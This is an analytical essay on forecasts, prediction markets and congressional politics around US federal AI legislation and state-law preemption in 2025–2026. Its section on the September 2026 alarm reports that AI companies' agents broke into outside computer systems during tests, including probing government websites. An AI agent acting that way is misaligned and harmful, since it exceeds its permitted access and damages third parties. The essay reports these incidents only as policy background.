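In April 2025, four traders on Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* gave a 34% chance that a national AI safety law would be in force before 2026. Around November 1, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models* (2025) gave a 15% chance of a law on cybersecurity, one narrow part of AI regulation, while the RAND crowd gave a 1% chance of any AI regulation. These two forecasts are inconsistent unless the Metaculus question counted something that RAND excluded, such as a security rule for the Pentagon's own suppliers. The Metaculus forecast deserves less weight because the question was open for only a day and accepted forecasts from bots.

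| Event by the end of 2025 | Forecast by | Date | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill on AI regulation | Metaculus | January | 65% |
| National AI safety law in force | Manifold | April | 34% |
| Law substantively regulating AI | RAND Forecasting Initiative | May 1 | About 4% |
| Law substantively regulating AI | RAND Forecasting Initiative | July 17 | 1% |
| Federal bill on AI regulation | Metaculus | September | 5% |
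| Law requiring cybersecurity around AI models | Metaculus | November 1 | 15% |

### Market prices for 2026

Kalshi runs a real-money market on AI legislation. Its contract terms, *AILEGISLATION*, cover products that use large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A "Yes" pays out if a new law forbids creating these products, limits how companies train them, prevents certain uses, or specifically restricts their sale to foreigners or Americans' use of foreign ones.

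A contract on whether AI regulation would become federal law in 2025 traded at 1 cent on the dollar that December, according to Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*. The 2026 contract opened at about 25% on December 29, 2025, and had ranged from 20% to 32% by June, according to Octagon AI. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* listed it at 32% in March. In early June, Coinbase offered $400 for a winning $100 bet, which implies a 25% chance.

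Polymarket, another real-money site, has a similar contract that omits the part about foreign sales but also counts laws requiring human oversight. Its price was 28% in May, according to Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, and 9% on June 3, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. Total trading rose by only about $1,300 between those readings. Kalshi's contract was no busier; Coinbase's page showed $8 of trading in the previous 24 hours.

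In a busy market, traders would quickly have closed the gap between Kalshi's 25% and Polymarket's 9%. Someone could have bought "Yes" on Polymarket for 9 cents and "No" on Kalshi for about 75 cents. If the two contracts covered the same event, one would have paid a dollar, for a profit of about 16 cents before fees. Both bets would have lost only if Congress passed a law that counted on Kalshi but not on Polymarket, such as a limit on selling AI products abroad. Both prices could be right only if such a law had at least a 16% chance of passing, and it is more likely that the gap lasted because few traders were paying attention.

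Play-money prices have the same problem. In October 2025, 21 traders on Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* gave a 13% chance of restrictions on AI models above a certain size before January 3, 2027. This is one of the few prices for anything close to an ambitious AI measure. According to Manifold, it was also 13% in April 2025, perhaps because nobody had traded on it since. Over the same six months, the price for restrictions on pornographic deepfakes fell from 75% to 43%. It should have risen, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which restricts them, became law during that time.

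Of these questions, the one with the most forecasters was whether the federal government would impose a new AI safety requirement on private companies in 2026. The rules, reproduced in Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, count both laws and executive orders, but only if their requirements depend on how capable a model is. In July, 820 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance at 21%, so the chance of a qualifying law alone must have been lower.

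| Event by the end of 2026 | Forecast by | Date | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on models above a certain size | Manifold | October 2025 | 13% |
| Law limiting large language models | Solflare | March 2026 | 32% |
| Law limiting large language models | Coinbase | June 2026 | 25% |
| Law banning or limiting AI systems, or requiring human oversight | Polymarket | May 2026 | 28% |
| Law banning or limiting AI systems, or requiring human oversight | ClearMarket | June 2026 | 9% |
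| Safety requirement by law or executive order | Manifold | May 2026 | 26% |
| Safety requirement by law or executive order | Metaculus | July 2026 | 21% |

All these prices are from before the September alarm and the November election. Less than four weeks remain, so a new law would have to pass in Congress's December rush.

### How the wording changes the answer

The same law can count on one question but not on another, even when their rules sound alike. The table below gives a plausible reading of whether five possible measures would count on each question, but the people who settle the questions might read the rules differently.

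| Measure | Hammond's bet | RAND Forecasting Initiative | Kalshi | Polymarket | Metaculus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law making chatbots reveal that they are AI | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Law banning companion chatbots for children | Probably | Yes | Probably | Probably | No |
| Law requiring outside tests of the largest models | Probably | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Law requiring a license to release such a model | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
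| Executive order requiring such tests | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Kalshi's bet would probably pay out if a narrow child-safety law passed, but probably not if a law required testing of the most powerful models. It's unclear whether a licensing law would count, because Kalshi's terms mention forbidding the "creation" of AI products, whereas Polymarket's mention "creation or release". According to Robinhood's page, the TAKE IT DOWN Act didn't count because it bans publishing deepfakes, but a ban on creating them with large language models would have.

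Suppose a forecaster gives the ban on companion chatbots a 12% chance this year, the duty to reveal AI 6%, mandatory testing 3%, and the executive order 15%, and treats them as independent. If nothing else could count, the forecaster's answer on Kalshi should be 12%. On a question with RAND's rules, it should be 1 − 0.88 × 0.94 × 0.97, or 20%. On the Metaculus question, it should be 1 − 0.97 × 0.85, or 18%. The chance of an ambitious AI measure is 3%. A journalist could report any of these figures as "the odds of AI regulation," even though they all follow from the same beliefs.

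Manifold's market *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* covers binding rules for models with hacking or biological abilities like those of Claude Mythos 5, made by the AI company Anthropic. In June its price implied a 35% chance, with seven traders. An automated trader bet against it because the market's terms exclude executive orders, draft regulations and export directives, which the bot considered the most likely forms of action. The bot estimated the total chance of a "yes" at 15% to 18%, and the chance of a law at about 3%.

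Executive action could still make the 2026 questions resolve differently. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House body called the SI Force told developers of the most capable models to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. That deadline might satisfy the Metaculus question if it rests on an executive order, but it can't satisfy Kalshi's or Polymarket's, because both require a law.

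### What a crowd of outsiders can know

Outsiders can read bills, count past laws and check how many days Congress has left. That information was enough to show that Congress was very unlikely to pass broad AI regulation in 2025. Outsiders also react quickly to public news. When the White House said in May 2026 that it was studying an order to vet new AI models, the probability on Manifold's question about safety requirements rose by about 12 points.

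Outsiders can't know whether a senator has privately objected or which provisions negotiators have kept in the defense bill. Prices could reveal such things if insiders traded, but Coinbase's page bars anyone with "material, non-public information" from this contract. Enforcement has become stricter. *Kalshi and Polymarket rush to update their policies* (Sweet, 2026) reported that both companies added safeguards and surveillance tools in March after two senators announced legislation that threatened their business. If the rules work, an aide who knows that an AI provision has survived negotiations can't bet on it, and the price won't reflect what the aide knows.

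People with a stake in a bill may also trade to make it look more or less likely to pass, as the law firm K&L Gates warned in *2026 Mid Year Prediction Market Report* (2026). There is no evidence that anyone has done this with AI legislation, but a lobbyist who wanted reporters to think a bill had momentum could probably move some of these prices for less than the cost of a fundraising dinner.

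## Predictions about a national AI framework that would override state laws

Officials who want a bill to look likely to pass can give reporters optimistic predictions instead of spending money on a prediction market. From mid-2025 to the summer of 2026, White House advisers and several Republican lawmakers tried to replace state AI laws with a national framework, and some of them said publicly that Congress could pass one soon. By the end of that summer, neither chamber had passed one. Reporters, lobbyists and anonymous congressional staff had been more doubtful, and so far they have been right.

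### The moratorium vote of July 2025

The effort began with a provision in the House Republicans' 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. While the bill was pending, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said in NOTUS's *House Republicans Want to Block States From Regulating AI* that he was confident the final bill would include the moratorium. He hoped a comprehensive federal AI law would follow in "months, not years". NOTUS pointed out that nobody had introduced such legislation in that Congress.

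The House passed its budget bill with the moratorium in it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz negotiated a weaker version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she abandoned the deal less than 24 hours later, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* gives the committee Democrats' account). The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, and Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on July 4 (Inside Privacy, *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*).

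Fewer senators opposed preemption than the 99–1 vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium he had proposed, probably because it was bound to lose without Blackburn. Even so, the defeat was a bad sign for later attempts, because a separate preemption bill would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, while the budget bill needed only a simple majority. Alix Fraser of the advocacy group Issue One told Axios that the budget bill had been "the best possibility for something this bad to get through".

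Opponents of the moratorium made predictions too. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said the battle was not over, and he was right. Eric Kashdan of the Campaign Legal Center expected Congress to give up on blocking state AI laws and pass federal rules instead, but it did neither over the following year.

### The White House framework and the forecasts of March 2026

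After further attempts to pass preemption failed, Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. It also directed two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to recommend a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety or on a state government's own use of AI.

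When Kratsios testified to a House panel in January, he avoided details of what the White House would propose, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). The White House released four pages of recommendations on March 20. Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) counts 27 of them.

A law that closely followed the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would have been binding but not ambitious. Among other things, it would have required AI services likely to attract minors to check users' ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It would have done much less about the most capable models. The White House wanted security agencies to have enough expertise to understand those models, but it opposed any new federal rulemaking body for AI and wanted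 to bar states from regulating AI development.

Kratsios and Sacks spent the next week promoting the framework. On March 24, Kratsios said "We have a big challenge ahead of us" but added that the White House was "optimistic that we can try to get something done this year", according to Route Fifty's *GOP policy leads highlight child safety as key step* (2026). Taken literally, the second remark predicts only an attempt. The next day he called the process "early innings" (GovCIO Media's *White House Sets Sights on National AI Legislation by 2027*).

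Sacks was more definite, saying on March 26 that Congress could pass a bipartisan bill within months and that the framework had received "a very good reception from Capitol Hill" (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026)). His 130-day term as a special adviser ran out at about the same time. House Speaker Mike Johnson called inaction "unacceptable" but did not say when the House would take up a bill (Mueller's *White House doubles down on AI bill* (2026)).

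Others were less hopeful. Bloomberg Government published *Trump AI Framework Heads for Uphill Battle in Uncertain Congress* (2026) three days after the framework appeared. By mid-April it was citing the Iran war, government funding and the midterm elections as competition for Congress's time. Tony Samp, who heads AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, told Route Fifty that a children's safety package would be harder to pass with a moratorium attached. An anonymous industry source said there was "no consensus around blanket preemption". In April only 11% of the staff who answered The Canvass thought a federal AI framework was likely in that Congress.

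The fullest assessment of the framework's chances is Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Tech* (2026), a news analysis from late March that the California Democrat's office reposted. It lists subjects that Democrats thought the framework had neglected, including labor, privacy and transparency. Democrats would have more bargaining power if they won the House in November, and Lieu, a member of the party's House leadership, thought they should wait. The same prospect gave Republicans a reason to make concessions while they still held both chambers. If negotiators reached no deal before the election, they could still try to add one to the defense bill in December.

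The odds also fell on Manifold's play-money market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* from 38% in November 2025, with six traders, to 24% by March 2026, with 13 traders. The market's criteria are broad, because a law that overrode only a few kinds of state AI regulation would count, though an executive order would not.

Part of that fall happened because less time remained to pass a law. If the monthly chance of a law passing had stayed constant, 38% with about thirteen and a half months left would have become roughly 29% with nine and a half months left. The expected fall would be smaller if traders thought a law was most likely to pass in the December rush. The rest of the fall suggests that traders had become more pessimistic, but there were so few of them that one person's bet could have caused it.

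### Rival bills in the summer of 2026

On June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plans would have to cover the security of unreleased models and the danger of a model used inside the company evading oversight. Penalties for violations could reach $1 million a day.

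The draft would also require developers to accept audits by outside organizations licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). This requirement makes the draft an ambitious AI measure, unlike the White House framework.

In return, states would lose the power for three years to regulate the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would replace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and would "federalize" state laws on the safety of the most capable models. State attorneys general would help enforce the federal standards, according to her office.

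The Washington Examiner called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but it met opposition from several sides. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the audits. The leaders of two large unions gave the draft a "hard no". Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter". The White House and much of the industry wanted preemption more than anything else in a federal law, but including it lost the draft support on both the left and the right.

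Four days after the draft came out, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was probably not the bill Congress would use to pass AI policy that session. The White House was negotiating with Blackburn instead. Her package would combine preemption with the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which covers AI imitations of people's voices and likenesses. Axios expected either effort to be "hard to pull off" with the August recess approaching in an election year.

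*Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) reports that Trump met Blackburn and Cruz on July 20 but did not give Blackburn's package a final endorsement. The next day Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that if Blackburn introduced her bill with narrow preemption language, he intended to mark it up and expected to support it. He had reportedly hoped to hold a markup of AI bills on July 29, but NAMIC (2026), a trade group for insurers, warned its members that the markup might slip, perhaps to September.

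Duball also counted the days left in the year when both chambers were due to be in session, and as of July 21 there were 33. That was enough time to pass a bill that leaders agreed on, since the TikTok law took only 50 calendar days from introduction to signature. The more serious problem was that the president, Cruz, Blackburn and the House had not agreed on one.

Cruz's committee met on August 5 with no preemption package on its announced agenda (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz Announces Kids Safety Markup*, 2026). It approved four children's safety bills, including the Kids Online Safety Act and the CHATBOT Act, which would require parental consent before minors create chatbot accounts (Liu, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, 2026). The committee advanced at least one binding AI measure, but not the framework that the White House had promoted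 for months.

Three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, had meanwhile introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It kept the draft's central idea of audits and other oversight for the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), but with a much higher maximum penalty. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) listed it among the month's new bills, not among those that had advanced.

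When summer ended, supporters of preemption had a bipartisan House bill that no committee had approved and a Senate package that the president had not fully endorsed. The House passed its defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212. The AI provisions that Lau and colleagues described dealt with the Pentagon and foreign adversaries, but negotiators could still try to add preemption in December.

In August the White House also reportedly acted without Congress, finishing a voluntary system under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before releasing them (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

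| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Result by the end of summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Obernolte | Moratorium will be in the final budget bill | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Spring 2025 | Obernolte | Hopes for a federal law in "months, not years" | No law after more than a year |
| July 2025 | MacKenzie | Fight over preemption will continue | It did |
| July 2025 | Kashdan | Congress will stop blocking states and regulate AI | It did neither |
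| March 2026 | Sacks | Congress could pass a bill within months | Neither chamber passed a framework |
| March 2026 | Kratsios | Optimistic about trying this year, but "a big challenge" | An attempt, but no law |
| March–April 2026 | Bloomberg Government | "Uphill battle", "long odds" | Right so far |
| June 2026 | Axios | Either effort will be "hard to pull off" | Right so far |
| July 2026 | Cruz | Intends to mark up Blackburn's package if she introduces it | Left off the August 5 agenda |
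| July 2026 | Blackburn | Package will pass by the end of the year | Still pending |

### Predictions meant to help a bill pass

The people with the most control over these bills were generally more optimistic than people with less, probably in part because they were trying to make their predictions come true. If Sacks had told Bloomberg that a law was unlikely in 2026, Democrats would have had less reason to negotiate, companies would have put their lobbyists on other bills, and states would have had another argument for passing their own laws. Samuel Hammond had made a similar point about self-fulfilling expectations when he announced his bet.

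Sacks therefore had reason to sound hopeful whether he privately put the bill's chances at 10% or 60%, so his statement is weak evidence about those chances, even if he believed it.

Each of Blackburn's predictions supported her goal at the time. In July 2025, when she was defending state laws, she told the Senate that it "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology". A year later she was sponsoring a federal package and promised to get it "across the finish line before the end of the year". In August she said of the Kids Online Safety Act, "we are going to pass this". She may have changed her mind because she now had the White House's attention. She was also leaving the Senate to run for governor, so this was her last chance to pass the bill.

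Obernolte's hope for a law within months was useful to him in the same way, because a ten-year ban on state laws sounds less drastic if a federal law will soon replace it.

People outside government do this too. In August 2026, *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Knapp, 2026) opened with the claim that Washington gets closer to passing a federal framework "every day". Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for AI safety laws, and he acknowledged having "a direct stake in seeing Congress act". He later warned in the article that the fight over preemption could derail the legislation. This warning is more informative than the opening claim because it was less helpful to his cause.

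Anyone who discounts Sacks's optimism as advocacy should also discount the pessimism of Democrats who wanted to wait for a better deal in 2027. Those Democrats had an incentive to call the framework inadequate, and they could make a law in 2026 less likely by refusing to negotiate.

In this record, the public statements of people promoting a bill added very little to what the base rate already showed. That doesn't prove that negotiators forecast worse than other people. Most bills fail, so reporters who predict failure are usually right, and the table follows a single effort over little more than a year.

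### What the negotiators did know

Negotiators have private information. According to the analysis that Lieu's office reposted, most observers had expected the White House to take longer over its framework. Sacks and Kratsios presumably knew when it was coming. In June, people involved in the talks with Blackburn knew that the White House was pursuing her package, while public debate was mostly about the Obernolte-Trahan draft. Anyone forecasting the draft's chances from its text and sponsors would have missed that until Axios reported it.

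But this kind of knowledge covers only part of the process and can quickly go out of date. Cruz helped write the 2025 compromise and reported that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", yet the deal collapsed within a day because Blackburn changed her mind. The White House also seemed to be reconsidering its position. In March it opposed creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI, but by mid-July it was considering an independent regulator to vet models, according to a Bloomberg report that Lau and colleagues cite. An adviser who accurately described the president's position in March might therefore have misjudged which bill he would sign in August.

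### Signals that cost something

A forecaster can partly separate information from advocacy by looking for actions that a bill's supporters would be less likely to take if it had little chance of passing. Publishing the text is one such action, because it shows opponents what to attack. Scheduling a committee markup is stronger evidence, since chairs seldom hold one unless they expect to win. A promise of floor time from party leaders is stronger still, because floor time is scarce.

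Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of evidence should change a forecast. Suppose a bill has a 10% chance of becoming law this year. Suppose too that its supporters would sound optimistic in 95% of cases where the bill was going to pass and 90% of cases where it was going to fail. After hearing an optimistic statement, the forecaster should put the chance at:

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 10.5%

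Now suppose that 60% of bills that pass have a committee date by this point, compared with 10% of those that fail. If the chair sets a date, the chance becomes:

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 40%

If no date appears, the probability falls to about 5%. The percentages are invented, but the comparison holds as long as supporters sound optimistic about nearly every bill and chairs schedule relatively few of them.

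In late March 2026, when Sacks and Kratsios were most hopeful, the framework had none of these signals. It was a list of recommendations without bill text, no committee had set a date, and Johnson would not say when the House might vote. By late July, the FRONTIER Act had text but no committee date. Blackburn's package had a possible date, but she and the White House had not agreed on the text.

Cruz gave the clearest signal on August 5, when he used his committee's time on the children's bills. In June he had said the planned markup was for "legislation that has a real chance of passing into law", so his choice of bills was better evidence of what he thought could pass than his earlier promise to support Blackburn's package.

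## The September 2026 alarm and the forecasts for the next Congress

In September 2026, five weeks after Cruz's committee passed over the preemption package, a public alarm about AI safety tested the idea that a shock makes Congress act quickly. Congress passed no AI safety law in the next twelve weeks, as the lawmakers who doubted it would had expected. But after earlier shocks, Congress usually took eight months or more to regulate an industry, so the lack of a law after twelve weeks is weaker evidence against one passing later than it may seem. Democrats, many of whom want strong rules, also take over both chambers in January. Forecasts for 2027 and 2028 now depend heavily on what President Trump would sign.

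### Three weeks of warnings

Over the summer, AI companies began disclosing that their agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into outside computer systems during tests. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a public post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Lau and colleagues. Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach the next day.

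On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman agreed the same day. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea but did not make similar commitments. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had broken into or probed American and Australian government websites, and it paused training of its most capable models.

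Companies facing regulation usually lobby against it. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, said he had never known an industry to ask for regulation, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the alarm was mostly about what stronger models might do, whereas Enron's bankruptcy had already cost investors billions when Congress took up accounting reform. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment" (Associated Press, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Lawmakers disagreed about whether September was such a moment.

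### The bills and the objections

Senators already had several bills to choose from. The table draws on Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and the reports named below it. It leaves out the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan's House bill.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do | What happened in September |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Set up an Energy Department program to test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control | Sponsors asked leaders for a vote |
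| John Kennedy (R) | Require advanced models to have a "kill switch", a means of shutting them down | Rand Paul blocked fast passage |
| Bernie Sanders (I) | Ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people | No date for a vote |
| Mark Warner (D), Brian Schatz (D) | Create an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and early access to new models | Ted Cruz blocked fast passage |
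| John Thune (R), Amy Klobuchar (D), with Cruz | Create a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws | Talks stalled before introduction |
| Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R), in the House | Require a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | No floor action |

Most of these would be ambitious AI measures. Kennedy's is a borderline case, because the company would decide when to use the switch.

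Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent on September 16. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the requirement could reach search engines and medical software, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence. Kennedy declined because another study could cause more delay.

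Warner tried the same procedure on September 29 with a new bill that did not yet have a number. It would have given the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Developers would have had 30 days to report a safety incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

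A failed request for unanimous consent shows only that at least one senator objected. Sponsors sometimes make requests they expect to fail so that the objection is on the record. Cruz's objection was more informative than Paul's, because Cruz chaired the committee that handles most AI bills and could have offered Warner a markup.

The most promising effort was the draft by Thune and Klobuchar, since Thune was the majority leader and could bring it to the floor himself. Reuters obtained details of the draft, which Stan (2026) summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it "as early as next week". A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) still called it the most likely route to action that year but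 expected difficulties. By September 29 the talks had stalled despite Thune's backing, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

### The recess and the White House accord

Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked him to delay the coming recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Johnson had signaled the House would do nothing on AI before leaving for six weeks. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that there was hardly any discussion of AI regulation at their weekly policy lunch on September 15, three days after Amodei's appeal. The Senate left at the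 end of the month.

On September 29, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams and independent auditors, with an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Roll Call reported that the accord leaves open making these steps legally binding later.

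The accord could make a law less or more likely. Johnson could cite it when reporters asked about legislation, and he praised it without committing to a bill. But the companies also agreed publicly in the accord to outside audits, which the FRONTIER Act would require. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, had suggested two weeks earlier that the industry should start by regulating itself and that Congress could then "codify some" of the rules.

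### Scoring the September predictions

Several people made predictions specific enough to check. The table includes two that are still open.

| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | Result by December 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 10 | Gold's report on the Senate talks | Bill may be introduced as early as next week | Not introduced by September 29 |
| September 15 | John Barrasso, Senate Republican whip | No AI bill ready for a vote in the current work period | Right |
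| September 15 | Johnson | AI leaders will come to the White House, possibly within a week | They came two weeks later |
| September 15 | Rick Scott, Florida Republican | Doubts that Congress will "get AI done" | Right so far |
| September 16 | Kennedy | AI bill certainly impossible before the midterms | Right |
| September 16 | Kennedy | AI bill likely impossible in the lame duck | Open until January 3 |
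| September 28 | News From The States | At most, a weak measure on electricity costs before the election | Right that no safety law would pass |
| September 29 | Cruz and Klobuchar | No committee action before the election | Right |
| November 4 | Hashim | Bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act passes in the first few months of 2027 | Open |

Kennedy said an AI bill "would be impossible", then added "certainly, before the midterms; likely, during the lame duck" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). In context, "likely" means likely impossible, not likely to pass. He was also promoting his own short bill as the only one that could pass soon, so pessimism about larger bills helped his case.

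If "certainly" means 98%, the first half of his forecast has a Brier score of 0.0004, which is close to perfect. But it took very little skill, because only 48 days remained until the election and the House was about to leave for most of them. A forecaster who knew nothing about September and assumed a 5% chance of a law per year would have put the chance over those 48 days at less than 1%. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) had an even shorter period to forecast, because the Senate was entering its last week before the election.

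The second half of Kennedy's forecast is a better test, because Congress passes many bills in December. If "likely" means 80%, he will score 0.04 if no AI bill passes by January 3, and 0.64 if one does. But "an AI bill" is vague. Some people would count a narrow rule for children's chatbots inside the defense bill, though Kennedy probably meant legislation on the dangers of advanced models.

Both predictions of action were too early. The White House meeting took place a week later than Johnson suggested, and the Senate draft missed its date by much more. Like the Canvass respondents in 2023, people close to the process knew what leaders were working on but expected it too soon.

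### What the election changed

Shortly after the accord, company leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress, according to Gold (2026) in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*. Democrats won both chambers. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. Mesa's count the day after the vote gave them at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats. That morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 and 261.

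The difference between those counts affects how many Republican votes an AI bill would need. The next table gives the number needed if every Democrat supported the bill and every member voted.

| Hurdle | Lower count | Higher count |
|---|---|---|
| 60 votes to end debate in the Senate | 6 | 4 |
| 67 votes to override a veto in the Senate | 13 | 11 |
| 290 votes to override a veto in the House | 35 | 29 |

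Finding four to six Republican senators to vote for an AI safety bill looks feasible. Hawley wants mandatory testing of models before release, Kennedy wants a kill switch, and Thune and Cruz helped write a draft that would let the government block unsafe models. But they support different bills, and Cruz wants to override state laws as part of the deal, so fewer senators would vote for any particular bill than would vote for some AI safety bill.

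The election's biggest effect was to change who decides which bills get a vote. Johnson would not schedule an AI bill in September, but he will no longer control the House floor. Bracy says in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who is in line to lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wants to "rein in Big Tech". In the Senate, Cruz will no longer chair his committee. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wants independent testing and opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak. Most bills fail because leaders never bring them up, so this change should make a floor vote considerably more likely.

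Democrats are divided too. Sanders, an independent who works with them, and Representative Greg Casar want to curb the development of superintelligence and halt new data centers. Scott Peters, a moderate from California, has called the discussion "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact". On a vote that needs 60, a party with 54 senators would need six votes from outside the party, plus another for each moderate it lost.

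*Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* (Haven, 2026) argues that voters demanded AI regulation. Hashim, who also wants strong rules, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and puts more weight on campaign money. The industry's main political fund lost the one competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, while groups favoring AI safety won several, so members of Congress may worry less about angering AI companies. If Haven is right, members should fear voters if they do nothing, whereas Hashim's view implies that they have more freedom to act but less pressure to do so.

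### Proposals since the election

By early December, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had revised it, and a proposed SAFE AI Act existed in outline, which is a weaker signal than a published text. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass by January 3, Obernolte and Trahan will have to reintroduce it in a House where Trahan's Democrats, rather than Obernolte's Republicans, set the schedule.

Solender reported that Lieu has privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI. A select committee is a temporary panel on one subject, and House leaders can let it hold hearings without letting it send bills to the floor. Chairs of existing committees often resist such panels. When Nancy Pelosi proposed a select committee on climate change in 2007, John Dingell, who then chaired Energy and Commerce, fought it, and the House created the committee without authority over legislation.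 Pallone would have similar reasons to defend his committee's role in AI.

A forecaster should therefore find out what powers an AI select committee has before treating its creation as progress toward a law. A committee that can only investigate may keep AI in the news while giving leaders a reason to wait for its report. This happened in 2024, when a bipartisan Senate group published recommendations on AI, including at least $32 billion in spending, and Congress did little with them. Kennedy raised the same objection to Paul's study committee in September.

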